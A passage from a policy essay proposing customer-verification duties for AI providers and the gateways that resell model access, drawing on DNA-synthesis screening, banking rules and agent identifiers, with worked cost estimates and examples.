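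The Commerce Department's unadopted 2024 cloud proposal contained a similar duty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) returned to the idea and added that regulators should inspect the cloud companies' customer records.

Other proposals apply the check to people who use or alter a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests vetting anyone who wants access to a model's dual-use capabilities, which can serve both useful and harmful ends, and penalising customers who let unauthorised people use their accounts. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses making providers vet companies before letting them modify a model. A provider might have to refuse a company that had broken the rules with an earlier modification. Both checks cover only the party asking for access, so a provider would not learn from either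 whom a gateway serves.

CNAS deals with intermediaries more directly, though its concern is Chinese companies copying American models, not misuse in general. It wants the Commerce Department to blacklist foreign gateways that have carried traffic used for this copying and lack adequate customer checks. American providers would then examine more closely any new intermediary that shared servers, staff or payment channels with a blacklisted one. This would give foreign gateways a reason to vet their customers, even though American regulators can't inspect the gateways. CNAS also wants Congress to extend export controls to API access, which the current controls may not cover.

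Much of the necessary technology already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to govern models while people are using them and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. One of the 15 is linking each request to an authenticated account, which Ansari distinguishes from full KYC. The ratings assume a cooperative deployer, and Ansari found no method adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Ordinary gateways, then, mostly lack an agreement about who must check whom.

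### How DNA sellers check the end user

A laboratory can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A few sequences come from dangerous viruses or toxins, and the laboratory that orders one may pass the DNA on to somebody else.

Guidance from the US health department, described on ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page, recommends that suppliers, resellers and customers verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a dangerous sequence and keep records of each transfer. A guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests that the supplier start by asking whether the buyer is the end user and, if not, assess the third party as well. These are effectively KYCC checks, but they apply only to orders for dangerous sequences.

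Under an earlier federal framework, suppliers of synthetic DNA vouched for their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued this had left dangerous gaps and called for outside assessors to stress-test suppliers. The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, summarised in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify customers, screen all but the shortest orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test suppliers by trying to get past their screening. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to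 five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't bind privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend verified screening and customer checks to every supplier and reseller. Researchers and former White House officials similarly called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

AI providers can't copy all of this. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, but no such list exists for prompts, since a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a lethal dose. A DNA supplier also ships its product to an address, while a model's answer arrives in seconds. But AI providers could adopt the rule about when to ask about the end user. The customer's request would trigger the check, so most customers of an intermediary would never face one.

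### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to act on someone's behalf, for example by sending emails or buying goods. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account, the bank may not know which company ran the agent or who instructed it.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running copy of a system, roughly one chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would be linked to information such as the deployer's name, the system's safety certificates and any past incidents. An agent that created other agents would give each one a link back to itself. If one agent launched 500 more to send personalised propaganda, an investigator who caught any of them could trace it to the original. An API key can't do this because it usually identifies only an account or device, and only within one service.

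Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as control of critical infrastructure, and perhaps show it only to the authorities. A digital signature could prove who issued an identifier, but the system would also have to stop criminals from attaching a genuine identifier to their own agents. Chan and colleagues leave chains of deployers, where KYCC is hardest, to future work.

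*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that would require agents that take economically significant actions to have a registered legal identity. Businesses would verify that identity before dealing with an agent, much as banks check customers. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance and healthcare.

Agent identifiers would help a provider trace misuse starting from the incident rather than from the customer. The bank in the example could report the identifier to the provider, which could find the gateway that sent the requests, and the gateway could find the user. Criminals will leave the identifier off unless banks and websites turn away agents without one, but Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit such agents, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. Identifiers can also expose honest people to attackers, who could use them to target particular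 agents and their users, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

### A scheme built from the banking duties

Take a gateway that resells access to 200 software companies. A provider could adapt the duties of a correspondent bank as follows:

1. **Identify the intermediary.** The provider asks every new business customer whether anyone outside the company will send requests through its account. The gateway answers yes, so the provider verifies its legal name, owners and payment details.
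2. **Learn whom it serves.** The gateway describes its customers by type, country and expected traffic, and states whether any of them resell access. It might report 200 companies, mostly European, sending about 3 million requests a month. It doesn't list their names.
3. **Require checks and test them.** The contract obliges the gateway to verify its business customers, keep records, pass on the provider's rules and send a stable code for each customer. An auditor tests whether it does.
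4. **Monitor the traffic.** The provider compares requests with the forecast and looks for dangerous ones. If the provider can't see the prompts, the company running the model does this.
5. **Send a request for information.** If one code looks suspicious, the provider asks the gateway how long it has had that customer, what the customer makes and how the gateway verified it. The gateway has five working days to reply, or one if lives may be at risk.
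6. **Restrict access, then end it.** The provider can block the code, lower the gateway's limits or withdraw its most capable models. It closes the account if the gateway repeatedly fails to answer.

The provider should not publish a fixed amount of traffic that triggers step 5. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits to stay below the limit, as Egan and Heim describe. A relay could divide its requests among accounts in the same way.

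American law may complicate step 5. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services can disclose about their customers, and CNAS considers it unclear how the Act applies to sharing warning signs across the industry. CNAS wants official guidance that companies may share account details, network addresses and coded prompts. In the meantime, a gateway could ask its customers to consent to such disclosures when they sign up.

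For the most dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways into a protected network, a request for information comes too late, so users would have to prove who they are before getting access, even through a gateway. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already ties offensive security work to a verified person and organisation. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the program to the checks banks make on high-risk customers. A gateway could send its security customers through the same process and receive only a pass or a fail.

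The list of such capabilities has to stay short. If it included all computer programming, nearly every software company's customers would have to show identity documents, and the scheme would become the universal check it was meant to avoid. A capability belongs on the list only if it gives substantial help towards severe harm and few people have a legitimate need for it.

### What it would cost and what it would miss

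This invented example shows why it matters which customers a provider checks. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business accounts, and 5,000 of them resell access to 200 customers each. Of these 1,000,000 second-tier customers, 1,000 are harmful. A check costs $10 per customer, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The provider could check all one million customers, or it could use monitoring to pick out 250 suspect intermediaries and check only their 50,000 customers, who include 600 of the harmful ones.

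| | Check everyone | Check customers of 250 suspect intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 250 × 200 = 50,000 |
| Cost at $10 each | $10,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Harmful customers found | 90% of 1,000 = 900 | 90% of 600 = 540 |
| Harmless customers wrongly flagged | 2% of 999,000 = 19,980 | 2% of 49,400 = 988 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 ÷ 20,880 = 4.3% | 540 ÷ 1,528 = 35% |

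If the provider checks everyone, its staff must sort through about 22 harmless customers for each harmful one. With the targeted check, they sort through fewer than two. The universal check produces so many false alarms because harmful customers are rare. With 999,000 harmless customers, a 2% error rate wrongly flags about 20,000 of them.

Targeting misses 360 harmful customers whom the provider would otherwise have found. Finding them would cost another $9.5 million, about $26,000 each, and would put 18,992 more harmless customers under suspicion. That might be worthwhile if each of the 360 could help start an epidemic, but not if most were writing fake reviews. This is the case for verifying everyone who wants the most dangerous capabilities and using targeted checks for everything else.

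The advantage depends entirely on choosing the right intermediaries. If the provider picked 250 at random, they would have about 50 harmful customers in total. The check would find 45 of these and wrongly flag 999 other customers, so only 4.3% of the flags would be right, no better than checking everyone. The $500,000 excludes the cost of the monitoring that identifies the suspects, although providers already do much of this for other reasons.

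Verifying the names of customers who want dangerous capabilities would add to the cost. If 20,000 second-tier customers wanted those capabilities and each thorough identity check cost $50, the provider or its intermediaries would spend another $1 million.

### A toymaker, a health app and a relay

Suppose a careless start-up sells a talking rabbit for four-year-olds. A software contractor runs the chatbot for this company and 39 other toymakers through one account with an AI provider. Under the scheme, the contractor tells the provider that it serves toymakers, and the provider then requires filters for young children and evidence of testing. If the rabbit starts discussing sex, monitoring may flag the code that identifies it. The contractor then tells the provider which toy the code belongs to, and the provider blocks that toy without cutting off the other 39 toymakers.

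The scheme works here without anyone learning a child's name. But if the toymaker tested the toy for just ten minutes, the scheme could still miss problems that appear only after an hour of conversation, as the Kumma bear's did. A toymaker that lost its access could also switch to a downloaded model.

**The health app behind a cloud platform.** The Ohio company runs its medicines chatbot on Claude through Amazon Bedrock and sells it to clinics. AWS holds the account and the traffic, so it would have to monitor the traffic and send the requests for information. Anthropic still has some direct connection to the company, since AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires a customer to notify Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has broken into its account. Anthropic could seek a similar clause requiring customers to tell it about medical products and answer questions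 about their testing. It would then know about the chatbot without seeing what patients say to it.

Cloud platforms can also apply stricter rules to particular models. Ansari describes a separate level of abuse monitoring at Google Cloud for certain Claude models, including Mythos and Fable.

If a patient asked the chatbot how to poison someone, AWS's software might notice, and the Ohio company or the clinic could identify the patient. The scheme would do much less about a wrong dose. A reply that recommends 50 milligrams instead of 5 looks like any other reply, and knowing every patient's identity wouldn't help AWS detect the error. Someone would have to find it by testing the chatbot, or a clinic would have to complain. The customer checks would only ensure that the complaint reached a company that could act on it.

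A relay opens an account in the name of a five-person design agency and says that nobody else will use it. Within a week, the account is sending requests about tax law, chemistry homework and computer games, day and night. The provider asks for an explanation, gets a vague answer and closes the account. The provider has caught the relay, but it doesn't know who the relay's customers were, and the relay can open another account.

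In the example, if 50 of the 250 suspect intermediaries were relays that refused to answer, and they served 300 of the 600 harmful customers, the check would find 270 people instead of 540. The provider could close the 50 accounts, but that would cut off 9,700 harmless customers along with the 300 harmful ones, and all of them could move to another relay.

Verified names offer some protection, because a relay that wanted to sell the most dangerous capabilities would need a real person to pass the check for each account. It could pay people to do this, but that is slower and more expensive than inventing a design agency, and the provider could ban each person it caught.

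### Who should audit the intermediaries?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the scheme because no supervisor licenses gateways or software contractors. The provider could inspect these companies itself, since it knows its models best, but it would see the names of the gateway's customers and may compete with them. The gateway could hire an auditor, but it could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

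An independent auditor that the gateway doesn't choose would avoid both problems. A public body could set the standard, accredit auditing firms and assign one to each intermediary, and the intermediary would pay a fixed fee. In the United States, NIST is the obvious candidate because it will already be testing DNA suppliers. CNAS wants NIST's AI centre to help write guidance on verifying business customers, and that guidance could serve as a first draft of the standard. The auditor would give providers the intermediary's grade but not its customer list.

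The auditor should test what the gateway does as well as read its policies. It could apply for 20 accounts using false company papers and count how many the gateway approves. It could then send suspicious but harmless requests through an approved account, ask the gateway who was responsible, and time the answer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes a comparable target for DNA suppliers, with 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. It also proposes keeping criminals from learning which suppliers might let an order through. For the same reason, an AI auditor should not publish which gateways failed.

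At $20,000 each, thorough audits of all 5,000 intermediaries in the example would cost $100 million, ten times as much as checking every customer. Auditors could instead examine the 250 largest or most suspicious intermediaries for $5 million and run a $200 test on each of the other 4,750 for $950,000. The total of $5.95 million would still be far more than the $500,000 for targeted checks. But several providers could rely on the same audit, and audits would also discourage harmful customers from signing up, a benefit not included in the example.

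An audit also needs consequences. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the rule until 1985, and few banks complied before then. Egan and Heim note that reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

Without a new law, the consequences would have to come from buyers and providers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal purchasing to raise standards among DNA suppliers. Governments could similarly buy AI services only through audited intermediaries. Each provider could independently offer audited gateways higher limits and earlier access to new models. Relays would stay outside the system, but a gateway that wanted government contracts or the newest models would have a commercial reason to know its customers.
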